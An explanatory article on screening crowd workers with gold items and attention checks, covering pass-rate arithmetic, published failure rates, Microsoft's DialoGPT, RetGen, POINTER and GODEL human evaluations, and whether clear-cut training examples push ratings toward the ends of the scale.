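# Screening crowd workers with clear-cut test examples, and how those examples can shift ratings toward the ends of the scale

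## How crowd workers are tested and how spam is caught

Crowdsourced evaluation means paying people over the internet to judge text, speech, images or search results, usually in tasks that take a few seconds or minutes. Researchers use it when the quality they care about, such as whether a paragraph reads naturally, is hard to compute. The people who take these tasks through an online platform are called crowd workers, or judges when they rate or compare items. Researchers never meet the workers, and the ratings look much the same whether a worker read the items or just clicked through them. Researchers therefore mix in gold items, whose answers they fixed in advance. The easiest gold items to make are clear-cut examples, such as a paragraph by a human author beside a string of random words. Many researchers also use clear-cut examples to teach the task, but a judge who has just seen the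 best and worst imaginable cases may then use the ends of the rating scale differently.

Much of the research on screening comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and closed on September 30, 2026. Amazon's page for the platform advertised an on-demand workforce and a "pay-per-task model". Kauffman (2026), who relied on the platform as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people once signed up. Employers, called requesters, posted small tasks. Workers chose among them, and the requester then approved or rejected each piece of work. Other platforms, such as Prolific (which recruits people for research studies) and Appen (a data-labelling company), use many of the same screening methods.

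### Pay by the item, and the spam it invites

Paying workers per item rewards speed. *Managing the Quality of Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff) describes the team's entry in a 2011 contest for search-engine researchers. Workers judged whether web pages answered a search query and earned $0.055 for every ten judgments. At that rate, a worker who spends fifteen seconds on each page earns $1.32 an hour, while one who clicks every two seconds earns $9.90 if the requester doesn't notice. Higher pay doesn't remove this incentive. For *SWORDS*, a collection of judgments about which words can replace others in a sentence, Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021) paid $0.10 for a task of 24 to 50 seconds so that honest workers would earn between $7.25 and $15 an hour. Someone who clicked through each task in five seconds would have earned $72 an hour.

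Spam means answers that a worker gives without doing the task. Some spammers click at random, hoping to blend in, and others give the same answer every time. Vuurens and colleagues also describe people who switch between honest work and spamming. Automated tools can do any of this faster, and since 2023 researchers have also had to deal with workers who pass the task to a language model.

Random clicks add noise that mostly averages out if enough honest people rate the same item, but workers who always give the same answer can outvote honest workers because their answers agree. Vuurens and colleagues saw this problem in a second dataset from the same contest, with 19,033 yes-or-no judgments by 762 workers. "Relevant" had twice as many votes as "irrelevant", and a first count labelled the large majority of pages relevant. They removed 256 workers who had given one label more than 80% of the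 time.

An honest worker who misunderstands the instructions can look like a spammer in a table of errors, but the pattern of errors is usually different. On an ordered scale, honest people who disagree tend to choose neighbouring answers. In the first dataset, 20% of the judgments by workers whom Vuurens and colleagues accepted were two or more steps from the consensus, compared with 35% for those they rejected. Misunderstandings also cluster by topic. Four of the rejected workers had strayed mainly on three search topics (fishing at Lake Murray, sudoku and home-built audio), where the query description called for references and software but the general instructions were to ignore promising links. Rejecting these workers left them unpaid and did not fix the problem, which clearer instructions would have solved.

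### Screens before the work starts

The first screen is the worker's record. Mechanical Turk let requesters restrict a task to people above a chosen approval rate (the share of past tasks that requesters accepted) and a chosen number of approved tasks. Lee and colleagues required an approval rate above 98% and more than 10,000 approved tasks. Approval rates are a weak signal because requesters approve work so freely. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on the forum Reddit, required 98% and 1,000 approved tasks and still found several prolific workers labelling posts at random or by a fixed rule. The paper's explanation is that many requesters avoid rejecting bad work for fear of reprisals on sites where workers review them.

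Requiring a minimum number of approved tasks makes it harder for newcomers to find well-paid work. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, found that 5,000 approved tasks was a common requirement. Workers who discussed it on Reddit reported taking between a month and a year to reach it, with a median of 2.25 months. At 20 hours a week, that median is almost 200 hours of mostly poorly paid work, because many better-paying requesters excluded workers who hadn't met the requirement. The estimate is rough, since it comes from a handful of forum threads. But the wage figures Kummerfeld cites also suggest that this work is poorly paid: the median was $2.54 an hour across the platform and $4.14 for tasks with such a requirement, when the US federal minimum was $7.25.

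Kummerfeld also tested whether a worker's record predicts good work, by giving two language tasks to workers in fifteen bands of approval rate and task count. Workers with an approval rate below 99% did consistently poorly on both tasks. On the harder one, marking every mention of two people or things in a document, fewer than a quarter of them reached a good score. The number of past tasks was a less consistent predictor. Workers with more experience did better on the harder task, but on the easier one, rating the sentiment of short texts, the middle bands did worst. Each band had only about fifteen workers, so a few individuals could have skewed these results. Kummerfeld concluded that requesters who want a minimum task count could lower it to 2,500 without much loss of quality.

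Workers must then pass a qualification test to be admitted to the paid task. *Easy, Reproducible and Quality-Controlled Data Collection with CROWDAQ* (Ning, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents an open-source tool for such tests. In its sample set-up, workers answer ten multiple-choice questions drawn at random from a pool of twenty, and have three attempts to score at least 80%. Some teams are far stricter. For *RiskCueBench* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can anticipate danger in videos, workers had to label 50 videos and agree with experts on more than 98% of the category labels, and seven annotators remained. Kummerfeld points out that unpaid tests shift part of the cost of screening onto the people who fail them, and favours a short paid task open to nearly everyone, after which the requester invites back only those who did it well.

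### Checks during and after the work

The researcher can hide gold items in the work itself. Lee and colleagues put two into every task: the original word, which the worker had to accept as its own replacement, and a random dictionary word, which the worker had to reject or mark as unknown. Using both catches workers who always accept as well as those who always reject. The team discarded every task with a wrong answer on either control, along with all the work of anyone who scored below 90% on the controls overall.

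An attention check requires no judgment of quality, so anyone who reads it carefully will answer correctly, whatever their opinion. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* permits two kinds, nonsensical questions and items that tell participants to give a particular answer. It distinguishes both from comprehension checks, which test whether participants understood the study's instructions. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of how people and language models read posts about well-being, placed three attention checks in every bundle of 30 posts and dropped the annotations of anyone who failed two. Allowing one failure is sensible because honest people make mistakes. Prolific notes that real participants often skip text that seems unnecessary, and that experienced survey takers may know how to pass a check without reading everything.

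Judgment times are easy to record, but they reliably identify spammers only when they are extremely short. Vuurens and colleagues found that their five fastest workers, who averaged under five seconds a judgment, were all spammers by their other measures. Of the 56 workers who averaged under ten seconds, however, 34% were honest. Honest workers can be this fast because people speed up with practice and can quickly dismiss a page that is plainly off topic.

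Finally, the researcher can compare workers with one another. Vuurens and colleagues used no gold items and no entry test. They removed the workers whose answers lay furthest from everyone else's, collected replacements, and repeated the process until the rest passed. In all, they rejected 281 of 543 worker evaluations. *Brexit Means Brexit* likewise dropped anyone who matched the majority on fewer than a quarter of posts, and later restricted the task to a list of workers who had matched it at least half the time. More elaborate versions estimate each worker's reliability with a statistical model. All these methods judge workers against the majority, so honest workers who disagree with it can fail. Of the 40 people who worked on both of Vuurens and colleagues' batches, 13 passed in one and failed in the other.

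### Admitting, policing and teaching

Researchers use gold items, often the same ones, for three purposes, all covered in Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*. A quiz before the work uses gold items to screen workers. Requesters also insert gold items throughout the work, at an interval they set, to check the workers they admitted, because some people pass a test honestly and start clicking carelessly later. Gold items can also train workers, who see the right answer and the reason for it after each one.

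Feedback on test questions teaches workers but also makes cheating easier, because workers learn which items are tests and can share the answers. Appen therefore lets requesters hide the answers, but then workers learn nothing from the tests. Ning and colleagues separate teaching from testing. Workers see the answers in the tutorial, but after the exam they learn only how many mistakes they made. Ning and colleagues advise requesters to improve the tutorial instead of using the exam to teach.

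The distinction matters for any effect on later ratings because a worker who gets feedback on clear-cut examples learns what the researcher counts as an extreme case and which answer goes with it. A hidden gold item shows the same extreme case without feedback, and an attention check includes neither the extreme case nor the feedback. Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, tested in two studies with 816 people whether attention checks change how respondents answer a well-established management questionnaire, and found no evidence that they do. Their checks contained no examples of good or bad quality, so the result provides little evidence about gold items that do.

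### The arithmetic of a test

People commonly rate machine output on a Likert scale, an ordered set of usually five or seven answers that runs from one extreme to the other, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" or "very bad" to "very good". Workers can also use this kind of scale to compare two texts, A and B, by choosing among "clearly A", "somewhat A", "no difference", "somewhat B" and "clearly B".

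Suppose that a gold item shows human text as A and random words as B. A lenient researcher accepts both "clearly A" and "somewhat A", so two of the five answers count as correct and a random clicker is right with probability 0.4. If the test has $n$ items and the pass mark is $m$, a worker who is right with probability $p$ on each item passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

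A random clicker has about a 5.5% chance of passing a test with a pass mark of 7 out of 10. This is the sum of the chances of getting exactly 7, 8, 9 and 10 correct, which are 4.25%, 1.06%, 0.16% and 0.01%. The table gives the chance of passing for other workers, and for a test twice as long with the same 70% pass mark.

| Worker | Chance of being right on one item | Passes 7 of 10 | Passes 14 of 20 |
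|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 40% | 5.5% | 0.65% |
| Always answers "clearly A", sides shuffled by coin toss | 50% | 17.2% | 5.8% |
| Honest, subtle items | 60% | 38.2% | 25.0% |
| Honest, obvious items | 90% | 98.7% | 99.8% |

A worker who always clicks "left" would get full marks if the better text were always on the left. Putting the better text on the left in exactly half of the items prevents this, because the worker then scores 5 out of 10 every time and fails. A worker who clicks at random scores even lower on average, because some of those clicks go to "no difference", which is never the right answer.

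Repeat attempts quickly weaken a test. Three independent attempts raise a random clicker's chance of passing from 5.5% to about 15.5%. A longer test lowers the chance of passing for both spammers and honest workers, but it excludes few honest workers as long as the items are easy.

The third row shows why researchers choose obvious items. If the items call for fine distinctions and honest workers get 60% of them right, more than six in ten honest workers fail the ten-item test, and three in four fail the longer one. Obvious items separate the groups better because nearly all honest workers get them right, so a wrong answer suggests a lack of effort much more than a difference in taste. Researchers also don't need a panel of experts to settle the answers. If an item draws many wrong answers or complaints, Appen advises requesters to suspect the item, and lets them correct it and restore the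 scores of workers who got it wrong.

### How many workers fail

Published failure rates vary widely. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) proposed a way of training language models to repeat themselves less, and asked crowd workers which of two continuations of a passage was more natural. Two gold items paired the true human continuation with the output of a standard model prone to repetition. As a third control, workers had to give reasons for at least 80% of their choices. In total, 63% of workers failed at least one control. Almost all of these failures were on the gold items, where 61% of workers got at least one wrong and 16% got both wrong. Only 4% gave too few reasons.

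Not all of these people were spammers. Someone who answers by tossing a coin fails at least one of two such items 75% of the time and both 25% of the time, a ratio of three to one. Welleck and colleagues report a ratio of nearly four to one, which suggests that some workers were reading the items and made one mistake. One of the wrong answers repeats the phrase "a film of the highest order" over and over. The other has an American politician of 1808 acting to prevent the Revolutionary War, which is absurd but reads smoothly at a glance. Two items are also too few to catch every spammer, since someone tossing a coin passes both a quarter of the time.

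Ning and colleagues report a similar figure from a pilot on their platform in 2020. When one requester posted a survey about whether sentences were acceptable English on Mechanical Turk with no exam, over 66% of participants were bad actors. They mention this in passing and don't give the number of participants, so it shows that such a rate is possible, but not that it is typical. It is still a realistic starting point for the arithmetic. If 66 of 100 applicants click at random and the other 34 are honest and right 90% of the time, a pass mark of 7 out of 10 admits about 34 honest workers and between three and four clickers, so roughly a tenth of the admitted workers are spammers. A pass mark of 14 out of 20 lowers that share to about 1%.

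More recent failure rates also vary widely. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) spent almost £800 on crowd ratings of summaries. It pre-filtered participants, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check designed to be simple and visible, but only 24% passed. The paper concluded that crowd workers were unsuitable for tasks with long texts and subjective judgments. In *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), where workers assessed the truthfulness of statements, 375 of 2,742 (14%) failed at least one quality check, down from 18% in an earlier task. The difference between the 76% and 14% failure rates does not show how many spammers each study met, because the texts, checks and platforms all differ, and a long summary gives an honest but impatient reader more reason to skim.

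Some careless workers also get past the checks. Prolific describes a 2025 study by Kay that gave people pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On Mechanical Turk, over 96% of the pairs correlated positively, as if people had agreed with both statements, and neither standard attention checks nor filtering for high reputation fixed the problem. Prolific's account calls for some caution because the company competed with Mechanical Turk and did well in the comparison.

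### Effort and fine judgment

A worker who passes a test made of obvious items has shown that they can tell human text from rubbish and are willing to look. Telling two decent texts apart is harder, and results from Welleck and colleagues give some idea of how much. Crowd workers who had passed their controls preferred the new model to the standard one 82% of the time, an obvious difference. Against the standard model with nucleus sampling, a better method of choosing words that draws each one at random from the likeliest candidates, their preference fell to 59% (47 choices to 33), too few choices to rule out chance. Language researchers who saw the same kind of comparison without knowing which model was which preferred the new model 83% of the time (30 choices to 6).

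The researchers may have been more sensitive to the faults of language models, or may have cared about different faults, and the samples are small. But the crowd workers had all passed the screen, which had not tested them on differences of this size.

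## Microsoft's comparisons of text generators, 2020 to 2022: human text and random text as test items

Between 2019 and 2022, Microsoft researchers built a series of text generators and had crowd workers judge the output. The workers saw two texts side by side, from two systems or from a system and a human author, and chose the better one. The question stayed nearly the same across studies, but the screening of workers varied a good deal. The researchers used human text and random text as gold items for RetGen, but reported no gold items for POINTER or GODEL. The group's only comment on how clear-cut examples affect ratings comes from a slightly earlier paper, *DialoGPT*, in which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) wrote that they suspected such examples had skewed their results.

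### Gold items in RetGen

In *RetGen*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) presented a system that looks up Wikipedia passages and draws on them as it writes. They tested it on replying to Reddit discussions and continuing the abstracts of scientific papers. For the human evaluation, they took 500 examples of each task and showed every pair of texts, in random order, to three judges.

Judges had to pass a simple qualification test, and the researchers checked them periodically for spam. For the spam checks and training examples, the researchers wanted cases with only one defensible answer. The good examples were human texts that they kept out of the real comparisons. The bad examples were "random generated text", which could mean strings of random words or randomly chosen machine output. Random words fit better, because the researchers call the cases unambiguous. Since judges always compared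 two texts, each test item presumably paired a human text with a random one.

The form asked three questions about each pair:

- **Coherence:** which text is more relevant to the context and follows from it better?
- **Informativeness:** which text has more specific content?
- **Human-likeness:** which text seems more like something a person would write?

Each question had five possible answers: "Clearly Text #1", "Maybe Text #1", a middle answer such as "Both are equally informative", "Maybe Text #2" and "Clearly Text #2".

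Judges earned $0.15 an item and averaged 99 items an hour, which is $14.85 an hour and about 36 seconds an item. A Reddit item had about 44 words of context and two replies of roughly 15 words each. Reading that takes nearly 20 seconds at 240 words a minute, which leaves five or six seconds for each of the three questions. The total bill of $5,400 would pay for 36,000 items at that price, but the published comparisons needed only 12,000 (500 examples from each of two datasets, four pairings and three judges). If the team counted each question as a separate item, judges were less hurried than they seem, although the form has all three questions above a single submit button.

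The table gives some of the results as percentages of all votes. "RetGen+" stands for a variant that generates 16 candidates and keeps the one most closely tied to the context and the retrieved passages. GPT-2 is an OpenAI language model from 2019.

| Comparison (A against B) | Question | A | Neutral | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit: RetGen against DialoGPT | Coherence | 43.7 | 28.3 | 28.0 |
| | Human-likeness | 36.4 | 34.0 | 29.6 |
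| Reddit: RetGen+ against human replies | Coherence | 45.9 | 23.1 | 31.0 |
| | Informativeness | 47.5 | 21.1 | 31.4 |
| | Human-likeness | 40.5 | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| Abstracts: RetGen against GPT-2 | Coherence | 32.1 | 41.7 | 26.3 |
| | Human-likeness | 29.7 | 43.6 | 26.7 |
| Abstracts: RetGen+ against human text | Coherence | 34.9 | 35.8 | 29.3 |
| | Human-likeness | 33.1 | 38.3 | 28.7 |

On Reddit, both versions of RetGen beat the human replies on all three questions, including the one about which text a person would write. The RetGen team speculated that real Reddit replies are more erratic and idiosyncratic than machine output, and did not conclude that the system wrote better than people. They added that judges of scientific abstracts may prefer whichever text is easier to understand, since few of them know the subject.

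Neutral answers made up 21% to 34% of the votes on Reddit and 32% to 44% on abstracts. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often judges chose "clearly" or whether the gold items changed how judges used the scale.

### What judges learn from an obvious pair

When one text is human and the other is random, the right answer is always "clearly". A judge who trains on such pairs sees what belongs at the two ends of the scale but gets no practice in telling "maybe" from "clearly". The RetGen instructions also include an obvious case for the middle button, which judges should choose when the two texts are identical, as they sometimes will be. The sample form shows such a pair, with the same garbled reply about a Danish missile printed twice. Judges therefore had examples for the two ends and the middle of the scale, but not for either "maybe" rating.

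This could move later ratings toward the ends of the scale or toward the middle, and it is hard to predict which. Judges who have just answered "clearly" on a run of training pairs may take that for the normal answer and start using it for ordinary differences too. But they could also keep the random text in mind as the standard for "clearly worse". Two readable replies hardly differ by that standard, so judges would need a larger difference before answering "clearly", and their answers would move toward the middle.

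The gold items could also change the ratings by changing who does the rating. A cautious person might answer "maybe" even when one text is nonsense, and the RetGen paper does not report whether that counted as correct. If it counted as wrong, the checks removed some cautious judges along with the careless ones, and the remaining judges would use the ends of the scale more, even if no individual rated differently. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) warns more generally that filtering out too many workers as spammers can distort the distribution of labels.

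Random text is also a poor test of the informativeness question. Random words may include names, numbers and technical terms, so a judge who takes the question literally could reasonably rate them more specific than a bland human reply. The researchers don't give their scoring rule. If they expected "clearly human" on all three questions, they were teaching judges that the three qualities go together. Scoring only coherence and human-likeness would avoid this problem.

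### The suspicion in the DialoGPT paper

The group trained DialoGPT, a conversation model, on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. In its human evaluation, Zhang and colleagues took 2,000 Reddit prompts and showed each pair of replies to three judges, who answered on a three-point scale (A, neutral or B). One competitor was PersonalityChat, an older Microsoft system trained on Twitter data.

As in RetGen, judges had to pass a qualification test and the researchers watched for spam. The clear-cut cases came from hand-picked human replies and from PersonalityChat. The researchers describe these cases in a footnote and add, "We suspect that this may have helped bias the results towards the extremes."

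The researchers don't explain what they had noticed, and they give no measurement to support their suspicion. They had no comparison group of judges who worked without the clear-cut examples. They also don't make clear what they meant by "extremes". On a three-point scale the extremes are A and B, so they probably meant that judges chose "neutral" too rarely, but they could also have meant that the winning margins were too wide.

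The published numbers fit the first reading. Neutral answers made up only 4% to 10% of the votes, even when the systems were closely matched. On human-likeness, the 345-million-parameter version of DialoGPT received 2,847 votes and the 762-million-parameter version 2,832, with 321 neutral. The systems were effectively tied, yet 95% of the votes favored one or the other. Against PersonalityChat, a much weaker opponent, the neutral share on the same question was 4%, so judges chose neutral only slightly more often when the systems were close.

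Judges who used the scale well could also have produced these totals. Two models of equal quality can still give very different replies to the same comment. One reply will often be better, and the two models' wins cancel out over 2,000 prompts.

DialoGPT's wide margin over PersonalityChat is easier to connect to the training examples. Judges preferred DialoGPT by 76% to 20% on human-likeness and 72% to 19% on relevance. The clear-cut cases presumably presented PersonalityChat's replies as the bad ones, so judges had practised marking this system down before they compared it with DialoGPT. They could have learned to recognise its style, such as its short replies, and to vote against it for that reason. If so, the vote exaggerates DialoGPT's lead, though DialoGPT may well have been the better system, as it also scored higher on automatic measures. Welleck and colleagues' controls, described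 above, had the same weakness, because the bad text came from the standard model that their new model later beat. Random text avoids the problem, since no system in the RetGen comparison wrote like that.

### Human text as model answer and competitor

RetGen's gold items may still have favoured human text, because judges learned from human text what a good answer looks like and then compared other human text with the systems' output. If so, RetGen's wins over human replies on Reddit are more impressive than they look.

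The training could also have biased judges against human replies. When the alternative is random text, a judge can pick out the human text by noticing that it is grammatical and on topic. RetGen's output is usually both, but a real Reddit reply may be neither if it is a joke, a fragment, or a reference that only regular readers know. A judge who has learned that "human" means fluent and relevant would then prefer the machine's reply. In the DialoGPT evaluation, one judge complained that "I was today years old when I realized this", a well-known internet joke, did not seem human-like.

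Hand-picking the examples may add to this effect. The DialoGPT team vetted the human text they used to train judges, which would have removed odd and careless replies, so judges learned a standard that much of the human text in the real comparison could not meet. A DialoGPT variant that chose among several candidates beat the human replies on human-likeness, 50% to 46%. Neither study included judges trained without human examples, so the size and even the direction of the effect are unknown.

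### POINTER: five judges and light screening

POINTER builds a sentence around given keywords, adding words between them in stages. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested it on news sentences and Yelp reviews. They drew 400 outputs at random from a test set of 1,000, and five judges on UHRS, a crowdsourcing platform, compared each pair of texts for meaning, fluency and informativeness. The five-point form had the same "clearly" and "maybe" answers that the group later used for RetGen.

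Zhang and colleagues write that their organisation had "lightly screened" the 145 judges, and that five judges per pair gave reasonable protection against spam. They don't mention using human text or random text as gold items. Extra judges help less here than in a majority vote, because the results are percentages of all votes. If one vote in ten comes from a spammer, going from three judges per pair to five makes the percentages steadier but leaves the share of spam the same.

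The table shows the results for the smaller of two versions of POINTER. Each cell gives the percentages of votes for POINTER, for neutral and for the opponent. CGMH and NMSTG are earlier methods for the same task.

| Opponent | Meaning | Fluency | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: CGMH | 60.9 / 17.4 / 21.8 | 57.7 / 19.9 / 22.4 | 70.4 / 12.8 / 16.8 |
| News: NMSTG | 55.2 / 21.7 / 23.1 | 52.7 / 24.1 / 23.2 | 57.7 / 18.7 / 23.6 |
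| News: human text | 21.7 / 21.4 / 56.9 | 16.6 / 20.0 / 63.4 | 31.7 / 19.0 / 49.4 |
| Yelp: CGMH | 59.8 / 17.3 / 23.0 | 54.2 / 20.0 / 25.8 | 69.9 / 10.9 / 19.3 |
| Yelp: NMSTG | 57.5 / 23.0 / 19.6 | 59.0 / 22.8 / 18.2 | 65.2 / 18.1 / 16.7 |
| Yelp: human text | 26.8 / 25.9 / 47.3 | 24.0 / 26.1 / 49.9 | 32.8 / 19.0 / 48.2 |

Human text won every comparison here, although there is no report of these judges being trained on it. This doesn't show whether training helped or hurt the human replies in RetGen, because a sentence from a news article is more polished than a Reddit comment, and POINTER had the harder task of including every keyword.

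The neutral votes are more informative. When Zhang and colleagues compared the larger version of POINTER with the smaller one, 25% to 28.5% of the votes were neutral, more than in nearly all the other comparisons. These judges used the middle of the scale more when the systems were similar, as one would hope, whereas the DialoGPT judges barely did. Some of this difference may come from the texts, since the two versions of POINTER start from the same keywords and their sentences share many words.

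Agreement between the POINTER judges was low. The researchers measured it with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between judges of the same item and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were dealt out to items at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. POINTER's values were 0.23 for news and 0.18 for Yelp, so judges of the same pair disagreed about 80% as much as chance would produce. With 2,000 votes per comparison the preferences for POINTER over the older methods are still clear, but individual ratings say little about individual texts.

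*A Controllable Model of Grounded Response Generation* (2020), by an overlapping team, used different protections. It assigned three to four judges to each pair and blocked judges whose performance metrics were poor.

### GODEL: experienced workers and a realistic example

By 2022 the group had moved to goal-directed dialogue, such as booking a restaurant. In *GODEL*, Peng, Galley and colleagues (2022) compared their model with T5, the Google model they had built it from. They hired Mechanical Turk workers with "master" status and an acceptance rate above 95%. The workers went through 4,137 examples from four datasets and judged which of two replies was more useful, more human and socially safer. The five answers ran from "A is much more useful" through "somewhat more" and "equally" to "B is much more useful", with matching wording for the other two questions.

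Peng and colleagues report no gold items, but they showed judges a worked example. A customer wants an expensive Chinese restaurant in the centre of town. Response A names one, and Response B suggests the same restaurant and offers to make a reservation or give the address. The explanation says that B seems more useful because it is more proactive, and more human because it behaves like a clerk. Both replies are fluent and relevant, so the example shows judges a difference similar in size to those in the real task.

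The example is less helpful on safety. In the general instructions, the researchers tell judges that B is "probably safer" because A sounds abrupt, but in the explanation below the example, they call the two replies equally safe.

GODEL won on usefulness by 47.8% to 29.7%, on human-likeness by 40.8% to 22.2% and on safety by 27.4% to 16.5%. The remaining votes, presumably the ties, come to 23%, 37% and 56%. Agreement was again low:

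| Dataset | Useful | Human | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ (bookings and local information) | 0.438 | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia (chat based on articles) | 0.201 | 0.244 | 0.070 |
| Wizard of the Internet (chat based on web searches) | 0.243 | 0.046 | 0.129 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.081 | 0.067 | 0.076 |
| All four | 0.263 | 0.196 | 0.140 |

Peng and colleagues attribute the low figures on CoQA to its short factual answers, which are hard for judges to tell apart. They see the higher overall figure for usefulness as a reason to ask about it more often. The contradictory guidance on safety may have lowered agreement on that question, although most pairs of polite replies would be hard to separate on safety anyway.

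Low agreement is not evidence for or against a skewed scale. Peng and colleagues used the version of alpha that squares the distance between two ratings. If every judge exaggerated by the same factor, turning each "somewhat" into "much" and leaving ties unchanged, $D_o$ and $D_e$ would grow in proportion and alpha would not change.

### Collapsing five points to three

For POINTER, RetGen and GODEL, judges answered on a five-point scale, but the researchers merged the "clearly" and "maybe" answers before publishing. They reported wins, neutral votes and losses for each POINTER and RetGen comparison, and only each side's wins for GODEL. The RetGen team say they collapsed the scale for clarity. Merging the answers makes the tables easier to read, but it also removes much of the information needed to assess the effect of clear-cut examples.

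The most direct measure is the endpoint share, the fraction of all ratings on the two outermost points. Here is an invented set of 100 votes, followed by two ways training on obvious examples might change it.

| | Clearly A | Maybe A | Neutral | Maybe B | Clearly B | Endpoint share | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without obvious examples | 12 | 28 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 22% | 40 / 30 / 30 |
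| 25 votes move from "maybe" to "clearly" | 27 | 13 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 47% | 40 / 30 / 30 |
| 10 votes move from neutral to "maybe" | 12 | 34 | 20 | 24 | 10 | 22% | 46 / 20 / 34 |

In the second row, the endpoint share more than doubles but the published result stays the same, so a reader of the table could not detect the change. Collapsing does protect the comparison against this kind of shift, because one judge's "clearly" counts the same as another's "maybe".

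A move out of neutral, as in the third row, remains visible and changes the result. It adds votes to both sides, and the winner's lead can grow or shrink depending on how the formerly neutral votes divide. To recognise the shift, a researcher would need ratings of the same texts by judges who had not seen the obvious examples, and none of these studies has them. The next best option is to compare neutral shares across the four evaluations. The neutral share for GODEL is 100% minus both sides' wins.

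| Evaluation | Clear-cut examples reported | Scale | Neutral share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | Human replies and PersonalityChat | 3 points | 4–10% |
| POINTER | None | 5 points | 11–29% |
| RetGen, Reddit | Human and random text | 5 points | 21–34% |
| RetGen, abstracts | Human and random text | 5 points | 32–44% |
| GODEL | None (one realistic worked example) | 5 points | 17–72% |

RetGen has more neutral votes than POINTER, though it should have fewer if obvious examples reliably drove judges away from the middle. The closest match is between DialoGPT and the Reddit half of RetGen, which both used the same kind of text, three judges per pair and human replies as the good examples. Yet the neutral share on human-likeness was 4% to 6% in DialoGPT and 28% to 34% in the Reddit half of RetGen. Between the two studies, the group added the "maybe" answers, replaced PersonalityChat with random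 text as the bad example, and tested different systems. Any of these changes could have moved the neutral share, as could the instruction to choose the middle for identical texts.

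## The CrowdFlower and eBay experiment of 2010: changing the mix of correct answers in training

Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, compared workers who had trained on different gold items, which none of the Microsoft evaluations did. Their workers had a simpler task, judging whether a shop's search engine had returned the right product. Edmonds worked at eBay and the other three researchers at CrowdFlower, a company that ran crowdsourcing jobs with built-in gold items. On earlier jobs they had seen workers' answers follow the mix of correct answers in the gold items, so they gave each of five groups a different mix and had every group label the same search results.

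### Five groups, one set of search results

Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a query, such as "LCD monitor" or "epiphone guitar", with a product that the search had returned, and chose one of four labels. "Matching" meant the product that the shopper most likely wanted, such as an iPhone for the query "iphone". "Not Matching" meant a related but different product, such as an iPhone case for the same query. "Off Topic" meant an unrelated product, such as a car whose listing contained the word "iPod", and "Spam" covered solicitations and pornography.

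Before any paid work, each worker had to get through 20 gold items. After that, five gold items accompanied every 20 ordinary results. Workers who made a mistake on a gold item saw the correct answer and the reason for it, and those who made too many mistakes got a warning and then a ban. The job paid 20 cents for 25 results. Le and colleagues considered this extremely high for the platform and wanted it to attract spammers as well as honest workers.

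The instructions, layout and pay were the same for all five groups, and only the mix of gold items differed:

| Correct answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 72.7% | 58% | 45.3% | 34.7% | 12.7% | 14.5% |
| Not Matching | 8% | 23.3% | 47.3% | 56% | 84% | 82.67% |
| Off Topic | 19.3% | 18% | 7.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Spam | 0% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.33% |

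Group 5 trained on a representative mix, close to the test set's. Le and colleagues call group 3's mix uniform, but it was balanced only between the two main labels. A uniform mix of four labels would have 25% of each.

### Individual workers and majority votes

The next table shows how many workers took part and how well they did. Accuracy is the share of test results that a worker labelled correctly. Precision is the share of a worker's "Not Matching" labels that were right, and recall is the share of truly "Not Matching" results that the worker labelled that way.

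| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Came to the task | 43 | 42 | 42 | 87 | 41 |
| Did the training | 26 | 25 | 27 | 50 | 21 |
| Passed | 19 | 18 | 25 | 37 | 17 |
| Average worker: accuracy | 0.690 | 0.708 | 0.749 | 0.763 | 0.790 |
| Average worker: precision | 0.909 | 0.895 | 0.930 | 0.917 | 0.915 |
| Average worker: recall | 0.704 | 0.714 | 0.774 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
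| Majority vote: precision | 0.921 | 0.932 | 0.936 | 0.932 | 0.912 |
| Majority vote: recall | 0.865 | 0.917 | 0.919 | 0.863 | 0.921 |

Individual accuracy rose steadily as the training mix approached the mix in the test set. But even in group 5, the average worker scored below the 82.67% that someone would get by answering "Not Matching" every time. When one label is this common, accuracy is a poor measure of whether people are doing the task.

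The researchers collected five judgments of each result and took the majority label. These labels were more accurate in group 3, which had the balanced mix, than in group 5 (87.67% correct versus 85%). The published percentages fit a test set of 600 results, so the difference is 16 results. Nearly all of it comes from the rarer labels. The precision and recall figures imply that both groups correctly labelled about 456 of the 496 "Not Matching" results, but group 3 got about 70 of the other 104 right and group 5 about 53.

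Le and colleagues write that group 3 had the best majority vote on every measure, but in their figures group 5 is ahead on recall, at 0.921 to 0.919. This slip doesn't weaken their argument, since they expected workers who had seen mostly "Not Matching" items to apply that label freely.

### Learned expectations and other explanations

According to Le and colleagues, honest workers notice how often each answer is right and expect the same of new items. When they are unsure, they choose the usual answer, so they miss the items that break the pattern. Spammers can exploit the pattern deliberately, for example by answering A every time if 80% of the gold items have answer A. The researchers conclude that the gold items should not predispose workers toward any label.

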